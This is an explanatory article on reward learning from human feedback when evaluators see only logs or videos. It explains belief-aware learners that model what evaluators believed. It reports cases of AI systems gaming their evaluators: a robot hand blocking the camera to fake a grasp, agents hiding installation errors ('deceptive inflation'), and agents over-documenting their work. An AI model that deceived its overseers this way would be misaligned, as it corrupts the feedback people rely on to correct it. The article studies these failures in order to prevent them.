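# Reward learning that models what evaluators believed about outcomes they did not see

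## What goes wrong when evaluators judge outcomes they did not see?

Reward learning methods train AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare or rate samples of a system's behaviour, a program fits a numerical score to their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is routinely used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The standard method assumes that the evaluator, meaning the person or model whose judgements go into training, knows what the system did. But evaluators often see only a log, a video or a final answer and infer the rest, so their judgements describe what they think happened. Researchers have proposed correcting for this by including a model of evaluators' beliefs in reward learning.

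### Learning values from comparisons

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in each situation. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. The *return* of a trajectory, written G, is its total value according to the evaluator's values. In most formal treatments, each state has a reward and the return is the sum of these rewards, often with later ones counting for less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

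That search needs G, which is in the evaluator's head. Writing G out by hand can go badly even for a simple task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward formula that took two hours to write and was meant to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained from about 900 either-or judgements, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

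*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind that backflip. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and produces trajectories. An evaluator watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict the evaluator's picks, and the policy trains on those scores. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than one per cent of what the system did.

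To get from picks to scores, the learner needs a *choice rule*: a formula that turns a difference in value into a probability of preferring one option. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B))))

This is a logistic function of the difference in return. If A and B are equally good, the evaluator picks each half the time. The number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. With β set to 1, the evaluator picks A about 73 per cent of the time when its return is one unit higher, and about 95 per cent of the time when it is three units higher. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model, and AI researchers often call an evaluator who follows it "Boltzmann-rational". Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. *PrefO2O* (2026),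 a method for learning from preferences, still uses it.

People follow the rule only approximately. Christiano and colleagues allowed a ten per cent chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people keep making slips however lopsided the comparison is. The rule is attractive because researchers can use it to infer returns from choices. Enough comparisons reveal how often the evaluator prefers A to B, and each frequency corresponds to exactly one difference in return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier theoretical result that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return of every trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. So in theory the method recovers everything about the evaluator's values that training needs, provided that the evaluator saw both trajectories in full.

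### The hand in front of the ball

In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Training produced a policy that put the manipulator between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be grasping it. This looked much like a real grasp from that camera angle, so the evaluators believed the robot had succeeded and approved of what it did.

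OpenAI solved this problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. Showing evaluators more is the obvious remedy, and probably the best one when it is easy to do. But it worked here because someone had noticed the trick and could tell which fact the video left out. A designer who does not know what the evaluators are missing would not know what to show them.

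Later cases seem to have less to do with cameras. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted a checklist as complete. They also cite work in which people who lacked time or expertise overrated a model's answers and programs. In the second kind of case, evaluators may misjudge the output even when they can see the evidence. The causes differ, but in each case the evaluator has a false belief about what the system did.

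Such beliefs can easily arise in everyday use. People who give ChatGPT a thumbs-up typically have not seen the web pages it drew on, and Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on that feedback. Agents also now work alone for long stretches that few users watch step by step. *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

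### The error missing from the log

Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately small example. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. Once the driver is installed, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try to install it with a short addition to the command that discards error messages. The log of a normal attempt records success or failure. With the addition, successes still appear in the log but failures leave no trace.

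A log that mentions only the driver therefore has two possible explanations: the agent stopped there, or CUDA failed and the agent hid it. The evaluator's rating depends on how likely they think the second explanation is. In the example, a working driver is worth 1, a working CUDA 10 and a failed CUDA −5, with an extra penalty for hiding the failure. If the penalty is 1, stopping after the driver is worth 1 in total, and hiding a CUDA failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An evaluator who sees the short log and gives a hidden failure a ten per cent chance would expect a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

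| What happened after the driver was in place | What the log mentions | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Driver only | 1 | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Driver, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver only | −5 | 0.4 |
| CUDA worked | Driver, CUDA success | 11 | 11 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, and the evaluator rates it well above the honest one.

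A *naive learner* is a reward learner that treats feedback as if the evaluator had seen the whole trajectory. Given these judgements, it runs the choice rule backwards, as before, and recovers differences in what the evaluator *expected*, because those expectations drove the choices. But it attributes these differences to what actually happened, so it scores the hidden failure 4.4 points above the open one, when the hidden failure is actually one point worse. In general, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the evaluator, and training then produces the policy that looks best. More comparisons don't correct this error, because they only make the estimate of how good each trajectory looks more precise.

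With these numbers, the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator believes that more than five in six short logs conceal a failure. An evaluator who thinks four in five do still teaches the agent to hide failures, because they prefer even a small chance of success to a confirmed error. Lang and colleagues checked the calculation by training agents on choices from a simulated evaluator, and the agents' behaviour switched at the threshold the formula predicted.

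The evaluator did little wrong. They saw a gap in the log, weighed the possible explanations, and rated accordingly. If they also knew exactly which policy had produced the log, and reasoned perfectly, they would know how often such a gap conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues show that each policy's average score would then be correct, but no real evaluator has such complete knowledge or reasons perfectly. A policy can therefore get a higher score than it deserves when its behavior differs from what evaluators assume.

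The paper names two ways this happens, and defines both by comparing a policy with one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates its returns by more, on average, than the best policy's, and it also looks better overall to the evaluator. A policy shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates its returns by less, on average, than the best policy's, and its true return is lower. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation, as in the log example, without any plan to deceive.

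Overjustification is easier to miss, since keeping evaluators informed is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student with one hour a week of an adviser's time, who spends the whole hour documenting last week's work instead of deciding what to do next. Their software example involves an optional package that normally shows no message when it installs successfully. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to turn on long, detailed logging, even though the evaluator dislikes reading it. An evaluator who is too trusting causes the other failure, in which the agent skips the package and still gets credit for installing it. Telling evaluators to be more or less sceptical therefore does not solve the problem.

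Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always produces the same observation, and no policy is best by both the naive learner's score and the true score, then every policy that is best by the naive score shows at least one of the two failures.

### Crediting the outcome the evaluator had in mind

The ratings in these stories are still useful because they reflect what evaluators like. An evaluator who approves of a hand in front of a ball, thinking that it holds the ball, likes it when the robot grasps the ball. The mistake is to assign that approval to what the robot actually did, so Lang and Forré propose assigning it to what the evaluator believed the robot did. Training can then reward real grasping, even though the approved clip contained none.

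A reward learner that works this way is a *belief-aware learner*. In the log example, it would treat the rating of the short log as a rating of a mixture, 90% stopping early and 10% hidden failure, and use other comparisons to separate the two. The evaluator's choice rule is the same, except that believed value replaces actual value. The learner also needs an *observation model*, which maps each trajectory to the part the evaluator sees (the observation), and a *belief model*, which maps each observation to what the evaluator thinks happened.

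It is hard to find out what an evaluator believed. Suppose the robot's evaluator had noticed the gap between the hand and the object, and approved because the hand was at least getting close. A learner that assumed the evaluator believed the grasp had succeeded would then draw the wrong lesson from an accurate rating. The correction replaces the assumption that evaluators see everything with an assumption about what they believe, so it can only be as good as that assumption.

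The idea that people's actions can be explained by what they want and what they believe is much older than RLHF, and cognitive scientists had built working models of it some years before. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) argued that people infer each other's goals by running a model of planning in reverse. They assume that someone acts more or less sensibly, then work out which goal would make the person's actions sensible. The paper's models closely predicted people's guesses about the goals of animated figures moving through simple mazes. However, the figures in those models could see the whole maze, so their beliefs always matched reality, and the paper left reasoning about beliefs to later work.

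*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a model that infers a person's beliefs and desires together from their actions. In its opening example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open, but an observer who ignored his beliefs would have to conclude that he wanted to visit a locked door. In the experiment, participants watched a hungry student walk past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, find a Lebanese truck there, and turn back to the Korean one. The model infers that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene. It matched participants' judgements substantially better than a version that makes the naive learner's assumption, in which the student knows from the start where every truck is.

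*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that reward learning treat every kind of human feedback as a roughly rational choice among options, whether the person is comparing clips, giving an instruction or switching a robot off. Inferring values from such a choice requires the set of options the person had and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. For example, switching a robot off maps to everything the robot did up to that moment, followed by standing still.

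When evaluators compare trajectories, Jeon and colleagues take each clip to stand for itself, which they thought too obvious to need discussion. Lang and colleagues keep the rest of the framework, but take what the evaluator was shown to stand for the trajectories the evaluator believes could have produced it.

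## How does a model of the evaluator's beliefs enter reward learning?

A belief-aware learner differs from a naive one only in its choice rule. Lang and colleagues replace each trajectory's return in the standard rule with the return that the evaluator expects after seeing the observation.

### From a log to a choice

Write τ for a trajectory and o for the observation that the evaluator receives. The belief model gives a probability B(τ | o) for every trajectory, meaning how likely the evaluator thinks it is that τ happened, having seen o. For each o, these probabilities add up to one. The evaluator judges the observation by averaging returns, with the probabilities as weights:

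expected return of o = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

Lang and colleagues arrange the probabilities in a *belief matrix* B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying this matrix by the list of returns G gives B·G, a list with one expected return per observation. The choice rule then becomes

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β · ((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

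where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same logistic function as before. The trajectory that actually happened appears nowhere in this formula. If the evaluator sees everything and knows it, each row has a 1 in the column of the true trajectory and zeros elsewhere, and the formula turns back into the standard one.

The averaging comes from Jeon and colleagues. They assume, for example, that a speaker chooses an instruction based on the average reward of all trajectories that would satisfy it.

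This constructed example is simpler than Lang and colleagues' installation log. An agent either skips an installation or attempts it and fails. Skipping is worth 0, whether or not the agent reports it, while a visible error is worth −4 and a hidden error −6. An empty log means either a silent skip or a hidden error, and the evaluator assigns probability 1/4 to the hidden error. The reliability β is 1. The four middle columns below are the belief matrix, with each trajectory's return in the heading.

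| Log | Reported skip (0) | Visible error (−4) | Silent skip (0) | Hidden error (−6) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skipped" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Error" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1.5 |

The evaluator values the empty log at 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−6) = −1.5. This is 2.5 higher than their value for the visible error, so they prefer the empty log to the visible error with probability σ(2.5), or about 0.92. They prefer the reported skip to the empty log with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

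### What each learner infers

Both learners see the same choices and can invert the choice rule. If the evaluator prefers one option with probability P, the difference in judged value is ln(P / (1 − P)) / β, so a frequency of 0.92 implies a gap of about 2.5. The learners differ in what they attribute this gap to.

The naive learner, as before, attaches it to the trajectories that occurred. If each trajectory always produces the same observation O(τ), the return it infers is

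G_obs(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ))

up to a constant. In the example it values the hidden error at −1.5, because that is how the evaluator judged the empty log. This makes hiding an error 2.5 better than showing it, when it is actually 2 worse. The silent skip also gets −1.5, so the agent loses credit for something it did not do. (This assumes a learner that can give every trajectory its own score. One that had to score all skips alike could not fit these picks.)

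The belief-aware learner treats the same −1.5 as the value of a mixture. Let S be the value of skipping, V the value of a visible error and H the value of a hidden one. Comparing the two informative logs gives V − S = −4. Comparing the empty log with the reported skip gives

(0.75 · S + 0.25 · H) − S = −1.5

which simplifies to 0.25 · (H − S) = −1.5. Comparisons only reveal differences, so the learner can set S to 0. Then 0.25 · H = −1.5 and H = −6, the correct value. The evaluator never knowingly judged a hidden error, but they marked the empty log down for the chance of one, and that was enough.

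The learner can infer the value of skipping from the reported skip if it assumes that a silent skip has the same value. Without that assumption, values of −2 for a silent skip and 0 for a hidden error would fit the evaluator's choices just as well.

Asking evaluators to answer differently, without changing the learner, cannot always teach an agent to choose the best action. In a small example from Lang and colleagues, an agent chooses between three actions, which lead to outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, except that the action for *c* occasionally ends in *a*. Outcome *c* is the best, and aiming for it is worth the risk, but *b* and *c* look identical to the evaluator. The naive learner therefore has to give *b* and *c* the same score, however the evaluator answers. If that score is above *a*'s, the agent aims for *b*, which avoids the risk of ending up in *a*. If it is below, the agent chooses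 *a*.

### Where the one in four comes from

The observation model and the belief model are easy to confuse because both connect trajectories with observations. The observation model gives P(o | τ), the probability that trajectory τ produces observation o. It describes the cameras, logs and displays. In the example, a silent skip and a hidden error both always produce an empty log, and an engineer could learn this by reading the logging code. The engineer couldn't learn the belief model from the code, because it also depends on what the evaluator expects of the agent.

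For an evaluator who reasons perfectly, Bayes' rule connects the two:

B(τ | o) = P(o | τ) · B(τ) / Σ P(o | τ′) · B(τ′), summing over all trajectories τ′

B(τ) is the evaluator's *prior*, or how likely they thought τ was before seeing the log. Lang and colleagues build it from the evaluator's beliefs about policies. The evaluator considers each policy the agent might have, works out how often that policy would produce τ, and averages the results, weighting each policy by how plausible they find it.

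Continuing the constructed example, suppose the evaluator considers two kinds of agent. One skips silently in 40% of its runs and never hides an error, while the other hides an error in 40% of its runs and never skips silently. The evaluator thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the agent is the kind that skips. Before seeing the log, they give a silent skip a probability of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and a hidden error a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Both would leave the log empty, so after seeing an empty log, they give a hidden error a probability of 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 1/4.

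A more suspicious colleague, who thinks both kinds of agent equally likely, would arrive at 1/2 and rate the same empty log at −3. The observation model is the same for both people, so knowing exactly what the evaluators saw isn't enough for a designer to know what they believed.

With longer logs, the evaluator can update entry by entry. They extend each possible history by one step, using the policy's likely actions and the environment's likely responses, then give more weight to the histories that make the new log entry probable. They also revise their beliefs about the policy, so an early sign that the agent hides errors makes them more suspicious of later gaps. This requires a very capable evaluator who knows how the environment behaves and how the log works. The designer still has to supply the evaluator's prior over policies.

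### Evaluators who do not follow Bayes' rule

Lang and colleagues use the Bayesian evaluator in some of their examples, but their main results hold for any row of probabilities that adds up to one. If an evaluator never considers a hidden error, the row for the empty log has 1 for the silent skip and 0 for the hidden error, and they judge the log at 0. A belief-aware learner with this row would not treat the evaluator's approval as approval of hidden errors. It would also learn nothing about hidden errors from the empty log, since the evaluator was not thinking about them.

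The evaluator's beliefs can be unreasonable, as long as the learner knows what they are and they depend only on the observation. The model does not fit wishful thinkers, because their beliefs would change with their values and the matrix could not stay fixed while the learner searched for G. People may also have different beliefs about the same log, as Lang and colleagues point out, so a pool of evaluators may need several matrices.

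The model is stricter about how evaluators use their beliefs, requiring them to weigh every explanation in every comparison and choose according to the average. Lang and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for people. In the example, an evaluator might instead settle on one explanation each time they see an empty log, choosing "hidden" a quarter of the time, and then compare as if it were certain. They would prefer the empty log to the visible error with probability 0.75 × σ(4) + 0.25 × σ(−2), or about 0.77, instead of the 0.92 the model predicts.

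A belief-aware learner that assumed averaging would infer contradictory values for a hidden error from these picks, even with the correct 1/4. It would infer about −11 from the comparison with the visible error and about −2 from the comparison with the reported skip. A designer could at least check the data for this contradiction.

### Fitting the rewards

Real learners don't solve equations from exact frequencies. They adjust rewards gradually until the predicted picks resemble the recorded ones. The standard training loss, which Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model, is the *cross-entropy*. For one comparison it is

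loss = −μ · ln P(o preferred to o′) − (1 − μ) · ln P(o′ preferred to o)

where μ is 1 if the evaluator picked o, 0 if they picked o′ and 1/2 if they called a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the evaluator actually did.

Lang and colleagues keep this loss and put the belief matrix B inside P. The learner starts with an initial estimate of each state's reward and sums the rewards along each trajectory to get its return. It multiplies these returns by B to get the expected return of each observation, and the choice rule converts the differences into predicted choices. The learner then adjusts the rewards slightly in a direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Gradient descent, the usual way to find that direction, still works when the returns are multiplied by a fixed matrix.

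If each state has its own reward, estimating the rewards is ordinary logistic regression, with the rewards as the coefficients. The input for each state is how much more often the evaluator thinks the agent visited it in one sample than in the other, with later visits counting for less if the return discounts them. A naive learner that also gives each state its own reward would use the actual visits instead.

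Suppose that S, V and H all start at 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each pick, and the evaluator picks the empty log over the visible error. A gradient step of size 1 lowers V by 0.5 and raises S by 0.375 and H by 0.125, the same three-to-one ratio as in the evaluator's belief. If the empty log actually came from a hidden error, the naive learner would raise H by the full 0.5.

The belief-aware learner's first step therefore also moves H in the wrong direction, but by less. Comparisons in which the evaluator picks the reported skip over the empty log lower H again, because the possible hidden error is the only difference the evaluator sees between those two options. The value of −6 comes from all the comparisons together.

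Small probabilities make this process sensitive to noise. The learner divides the judged value of the log by 1/4 to get the value of a hidden error, so any inaccuracy in the judged value becomes four times as large. If the recorded frequency for the empty log against the visible error were 0.92 instead of the true 0.924, that comparison would put H at about −6.2. If the evaluator thought a hidden error less likely, the learner would need far more comparisons for the same precision.

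Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest exactly when the learned rewards reproduce all of the evaluator's choice frequencies. This result requires a reward model that can represent any reward function and data in which every possible observation appears. More than one set of rewards may still reproduce the frequencies. The learner also needs to know β, although a wrong value is fairly harmless on its own. If the learner assumes a β twice as large as the real one, every inferred difference in return is half its true size, and the best policy stays the same.

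The fitted rewards are a single best guess. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, a learner can instead keep a probability for each candidate reward function and update it after every choice the evaluator makes. The learner can use the belief-aware choice rule in these updates too. Keeping probabilities might be safer when the evaluator's choices are consistent with several reward functions.

Lang and colleagues tried the fitting procedure on two software-installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact belief matrix and a reward model that stored one number per state. Pairing up the possible trajectories gave 28 comparisons. The training labels were the evaluator's exact choice probabilities instead of individual choices, and the learner made 113,400 updates per training run. An exact planning method then found the best policy for the learned rewards.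 This setup cleanly tests whether the corrected loss works as intended, but it can't show how many choices a real project would need, because the labels had no sampling noise.

The matrix would also be large. A task with ten possible states and twenty steps could have up to 10²⁰ trajectories, each with its own column. Lang and Forré consider it prohibitive to write out such beliefs and doubt that people even have them.

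### When the learner does not know what the evaluator saw

The discussion so far assumes that the learner knows which log the evaluator was shown. This is reasonable if software generated the log and can give the learner a copy. But an evaluator watching a robot across a room might look away at the crucial moment. The learner may then have a full record of what the robot did but only a rough idea of what the evaluator saw.

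In this case the likelihood must also include the observation model. Lang and colleagues calculate the choice probability for each pair of observations that the two trajectories could have produced, then average these probabilities, weighting each by how likely its pair is. Averaging the expected returns first and then applying the choice rule would give a different answer.

To see the difference, suppose a faulty display drops the last line of the log half the time, which makes a log with a visible error look empty. The evaluator doesn't know about the fault, so their beliefs don't change. They now prefer the visible error to a reported skip with probability 0.5 × σ(−4) + 0.5 × σ(−1.5), or about 0.10. Inverting the ordinary choice rule gives a value of about −2.2 for what the evaluator saw, but no log has that value. The error log is still at −4 and the empty log at −1.5, and their average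 is −2.75.

The learner can still recover the separate values here. Hidden errors always produce an empty log, so comparisons between hidden errors and reported skips show how often the evaluator prefers an empty log to a reported skip. That frequency is about 0.18. Doubling 0.10 and subtracting 0.18 gives the frequency for the error log alone, about 0.02.

According to Lang and colleagues, this kind of unmixing works whenever any two different ways of assigning numbers to observations give different averages for at least one trajectory. This condition always holds when each trajectory produces exactly one observation, so a learner that knows the observation model loses nothing in that case. Once the learner has the frequencies for each pair of observations, it can use the belief matrix as before.

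Similar mathematics applies to a different problem, in which the learner has the incomplete view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that receives only noisy observations of a hidden state. It estimates the state by Bayesian updating, using an environment model learned from data, and puts rewards weighted by its own beliefs into the same logistic choice rule. They prove a bound on the resulting error in the rewards. Part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part due to errors in the environment model remains.

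The beliefs in that method are the learner's own estimate of what happened, so more accurate beliefs are better. Correcting for a misinformed evaluator instead requires the evaluator's beliefs, even if they are wrong. Suppose half of all empty logs actually conceal an error, and the learner works this out. If it used 1/2 instead of the evaluator's 1/4, it would solve 0.5 · H = −1.5 and value a hidden error at −3, higher than the value of a visible one.

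## How much can be recovered when the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly?

A learner with unlimited comparisons and a perfect belief model can still fail to learn what the evaluator values. In the constructed log example, the learner could work out the penalty for a hidden error only because another log showed a skip on its own. Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown in general, building on an earlier result about evaluators who see everything.

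### When evaluators see everything

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward functions fit the same data equally well, even if the data is unlimited. They prove that comparisons of whole trajectories under the logistic choice rule determine the reward function except for the reward on steps that can never occur and any *potential shaping*, which moves reward around within a trajectory.

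Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s). On each step from s to s′, it adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 for the state "driver installed" and 0 for all others. The agent then gets 5 extra when it enters that state and loses 5 when it leaves, so a trajectory that passes through it has the same return as before. In general, the additions cancel over a trajectory, except for the number at the starting state. If all starting states have the same number, every return shifts by the same constant.

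Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward function, but they do determine the return up to a constant, which is enough for training. Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by its effect on uses such as training. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, it doesn't matter which one the learner finds.

The result relies on evaluators making mistakes at rates that depend in the right way on how much the outcomes differ in value. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. An evaluator who never made a mistake would make the same choices between them if they were worth 0, 9 and 10. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two should take the coin toss in the first case and the middle outcome in the second. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the evaluator picks the middle outcome over the worst one about 73% of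 the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the learner can tell the cases apart. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error would not reveal how much the outcomes differ in value.

Belief-aware learning needs those sizes even more. In the log example, an evaluator who never made mistakes would always prefer the reported skip to the empty log, and the empty log to the visible error. A learner could infer only that the penalty for a hidden error is greater than zero but less than four times the penalty for a visible one, which leaves open whether hiding an error makes matters worse.

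### What no comparison can reveal

Lang and colleagues call a return function *feedback-compatible* if an evaluator who held it would make every choice with the same probability as the real evaluator. No amount of feedback can single out the true return function from the others in this group. They prove that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

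Here G is the true return function, c is a constant, and G′ is a change to the returns that meets two conditions.

The first condition is that G′ lies in ker B, the *kernel* of the belief matrix. The kernel contains every change in returns that averages to zero for each log when weighted by the evaluator's beliefs. Increases for some possible explanations of a log cancel decreases for others, so the log's expected return stays the same, and so do the evaluator's choices.

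G′ must also lie in im Γ, the *image* of Γ. The matrix Γ turns rewards for states into returns for trajectories by adding up the rewards along each trajectory. Its image contains every list of returns that some choice of state rewards could produce. This excludes many lists because, for example, two trajectories that visit the same states equally often must have the same return when there is no discounting.

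The overlap between the two sets is the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, as it does for evaluators who see everything.

The proof uses the fact that the logistic function is one-to-one. If G and G̃ give the same choice probabilities, they therefore give the same difference in expected return between any two logs, so B·G̃ and B·G differ by a single constant c. Each row of B sums to one, so B leaves a constant unchanged. Hence B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, and G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B. It is also in the image of Γ, because G̃ and G come from state rewards, and a constant can too because all trajectories in this setting have the same length. Conversely, adding G′ and c to the true returns raises every expected return by c, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

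If each trajectory determines its log, and at least two trajectories share a log, then there are fewer logs than trajectories. B·G then supplies fewer equations than there are unknown returns, so the kernel is nonzero. For example, if five trajectories could have produced a log, the log fixes one average of their returns and leaves four of the five free. The learner can then recover the return only by using im Γ, that is, by assuming that the evaluator's values are a sum of rewards for states.

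This ambiguity is more serious than the one from potential shaping, which changes the rewards but not the differences between returns, so the best policy stays the same. G′ changes the returns themselves and can raise one trajectory's return while lowering another's. Two return functions compatible with the feedback can therefore have different optimal policies, and the learner has no evidence about which policy the evaluator would want.

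### A skip that no log reveals

Suppose the agent in the constructed example stops reporting its skips. Only two logs remain: the one with a visible error, and the empty one, behind which the evaluator suspects a hidden error with probability 1/4. Write K for the value of a skip and H for the value of a hidden error. If the learner takes the visible error's value of −4 as its reference point, the comparisons give it a single equation:

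0.25 · H + 0.75 · K = −1.5

The true values, H = −6 and K = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do H = 0 and K = −2. The evaluator thinks a skip is three times as likely as a hidden error, so raising H by 6 and lowering K by 2 leaves the average unchanged. An agent trained on the second pair would prefer a hidden error to a skip, and a skip to a visible error.

The reported skip had ruled this out because both kinds of skip had to have the same value. In the theorem's terms, a change that affected only silent skips was still in the kernel but not in the image of Γ.

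A second evaluator could also settle the matter. The more suspicious colleague from the earlier example gives a hidden error a probability of 1/2 and rates the empty log at −3. If the two evaluators have the same values, and the learner knows what each of them believes, the colleague's choices add a second equation:

0.5 · H + 0.5 · K = −3

Only H = −6 and K = 0 satisfy both. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Disagreement between evaluators about the facts can therefore help a belief-aware learner. Disagreement about values would invalidate the calculation, a problem Lang and colleagues avoid by assuming a single evaluator.

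### Two installation tasks

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the ambiguity disappears even though the evaluator can't tell two trajectories apart. This is the earlier example in which the agent can install an optional package, here NumPy, after installing Python. If the log shows only the Python installation, the agent may have stopped there or may also have installed NumPy without logging it.

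The learner can infer the value of stopping after Python from the other logs. One log is empty, which can only happen if the agent did nothing. Another shows an error without a Python installation. Comparing the two shows that an error is worth 1 point less than stopping. Because reward depends on the state, the same 1-point difference must hold after Python is installed. The log that shows Python followed by an error has only one explanation, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 point more than that log.

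The learner can then use the ambiguous log to work out how many points NumPy adds. If the evaluator gives a quiet NumPy installation a probability of 0.9, they judge this log to be 4.5 points better than stopping. The learner divides 4.5 by 0.9 and finds that NumPy adds 5 points. If the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.1, they judge the log to be 0.5 points better, and dividing 0.5 by 0.1 also gives 5.

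This works only if the evaluator's values depend on the state alone. The second step would fail if the evaluator minded an error more after a successful Python installation than before one. The learner would then get the wrong value for stopping, and therefore for NumPy.

The same method fails in the CUDA task from the first section. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the addition that discards error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of these two successes. Both are actually worth 11. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 1 for success with error messages left on and 21 for success with them switched off would fit the feedback just as well. Lang and colleagues point out that the second value can be arbitrarily high, and that an agent trained with a high enough value would learn to suppress error messages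 even though the belief model is correct.

The paper's belief matrix also implies a second ambiguity in this task. When the agent stops, the log always looks the same as one from a failed installation with its error hidden. Feedback therefore cannot determine the value of stopping, as with the unreported skip. Recording which command the agent ran would remove both ambiguities. A designer could discover this before collecting any feedback, because the ambiguity depends only on B and Γ.

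### Noise and blind spots

An evaluator's information can be very unreliable and still leave no ambiguity about the reward. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions, *a*, worth −1, and *b*, worth 2. The evaluator initially considers both equally likely, then sees a signal that correctly names the action taken two times out of three. After a signal for *b* they expect 2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · (−1) = 1, and after a signal for *a* they expect 0. Their uncertainty shrinks the difference between the actions from 3 to 1, but a learner that knows their beliefs can recover the original difference by multiplying by three.

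The learner doesn't have to know which signals the evaluator saw. With only a record of the actions, it finds that the evaluator prefers *a* to *b* about 42% of the time. It can then use the observation model to calculate that the evaluator must prefer a signal for *a* to a signal for *b* about 27% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.

Lang and colleagues prove that this works for larger problems too, under three conditions. There must be as many possible observations as trajectories, the evaluator must be a Bayesian who rules out no trajectory in advance, and the matrix of observation probabilities must be invertible. It isn't enough for each trajectory to produce a different pattern of signals. In their counterexample, three trajectories have different patterns, but the third is the average of the first two, and the feedback leaves an ambiguity.

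In theory, a blurry camera that covers the whole room can be better than a sharp one with a blind spot. But with a blurry camera, the learner needs more feedback to be equally accurate. If the signal in the example were right only 55% of the time, the evaluator would see a difference of 0.3 instead of 3. The learner would have to multiply its estimate by ten to correct for this, which would also multiply any error by ten.

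Timing can also help recover the separate rewards of outcomes that look alike to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes enters one of two hidden states that the evaluator cannot tell apart. If the visit lasts one step, the evaluator considers one state more likely than the other, but if it lasts two steps, they consider both equally likely. The evaluator therefore weights the two unknown rewards differently for short and long visits, which gives the learner two equations for two unknowns.

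### Where the naive learner does better

If some ambiguity remains, the correction can make things worse. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions. Suppose *a* and *b* look identical to the evaluator and are both worth 0, while *c* looks different and is worth 1. The evaluator can't tell *a* from *b* but correctly rates both at 0. The naive learner takes this rating at face value, and the agent chooses *c*.

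The belief-aware learner learns only that *a* and *b* are worth 0 on average. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, values of 2 for *a* and −2 for *b* fit the feedback perfectly, with the same training loss as the true values, and an agent trained on them would choose *a*. In a similar example, the learner can rank a hidden action first even if it is the worst of the three.

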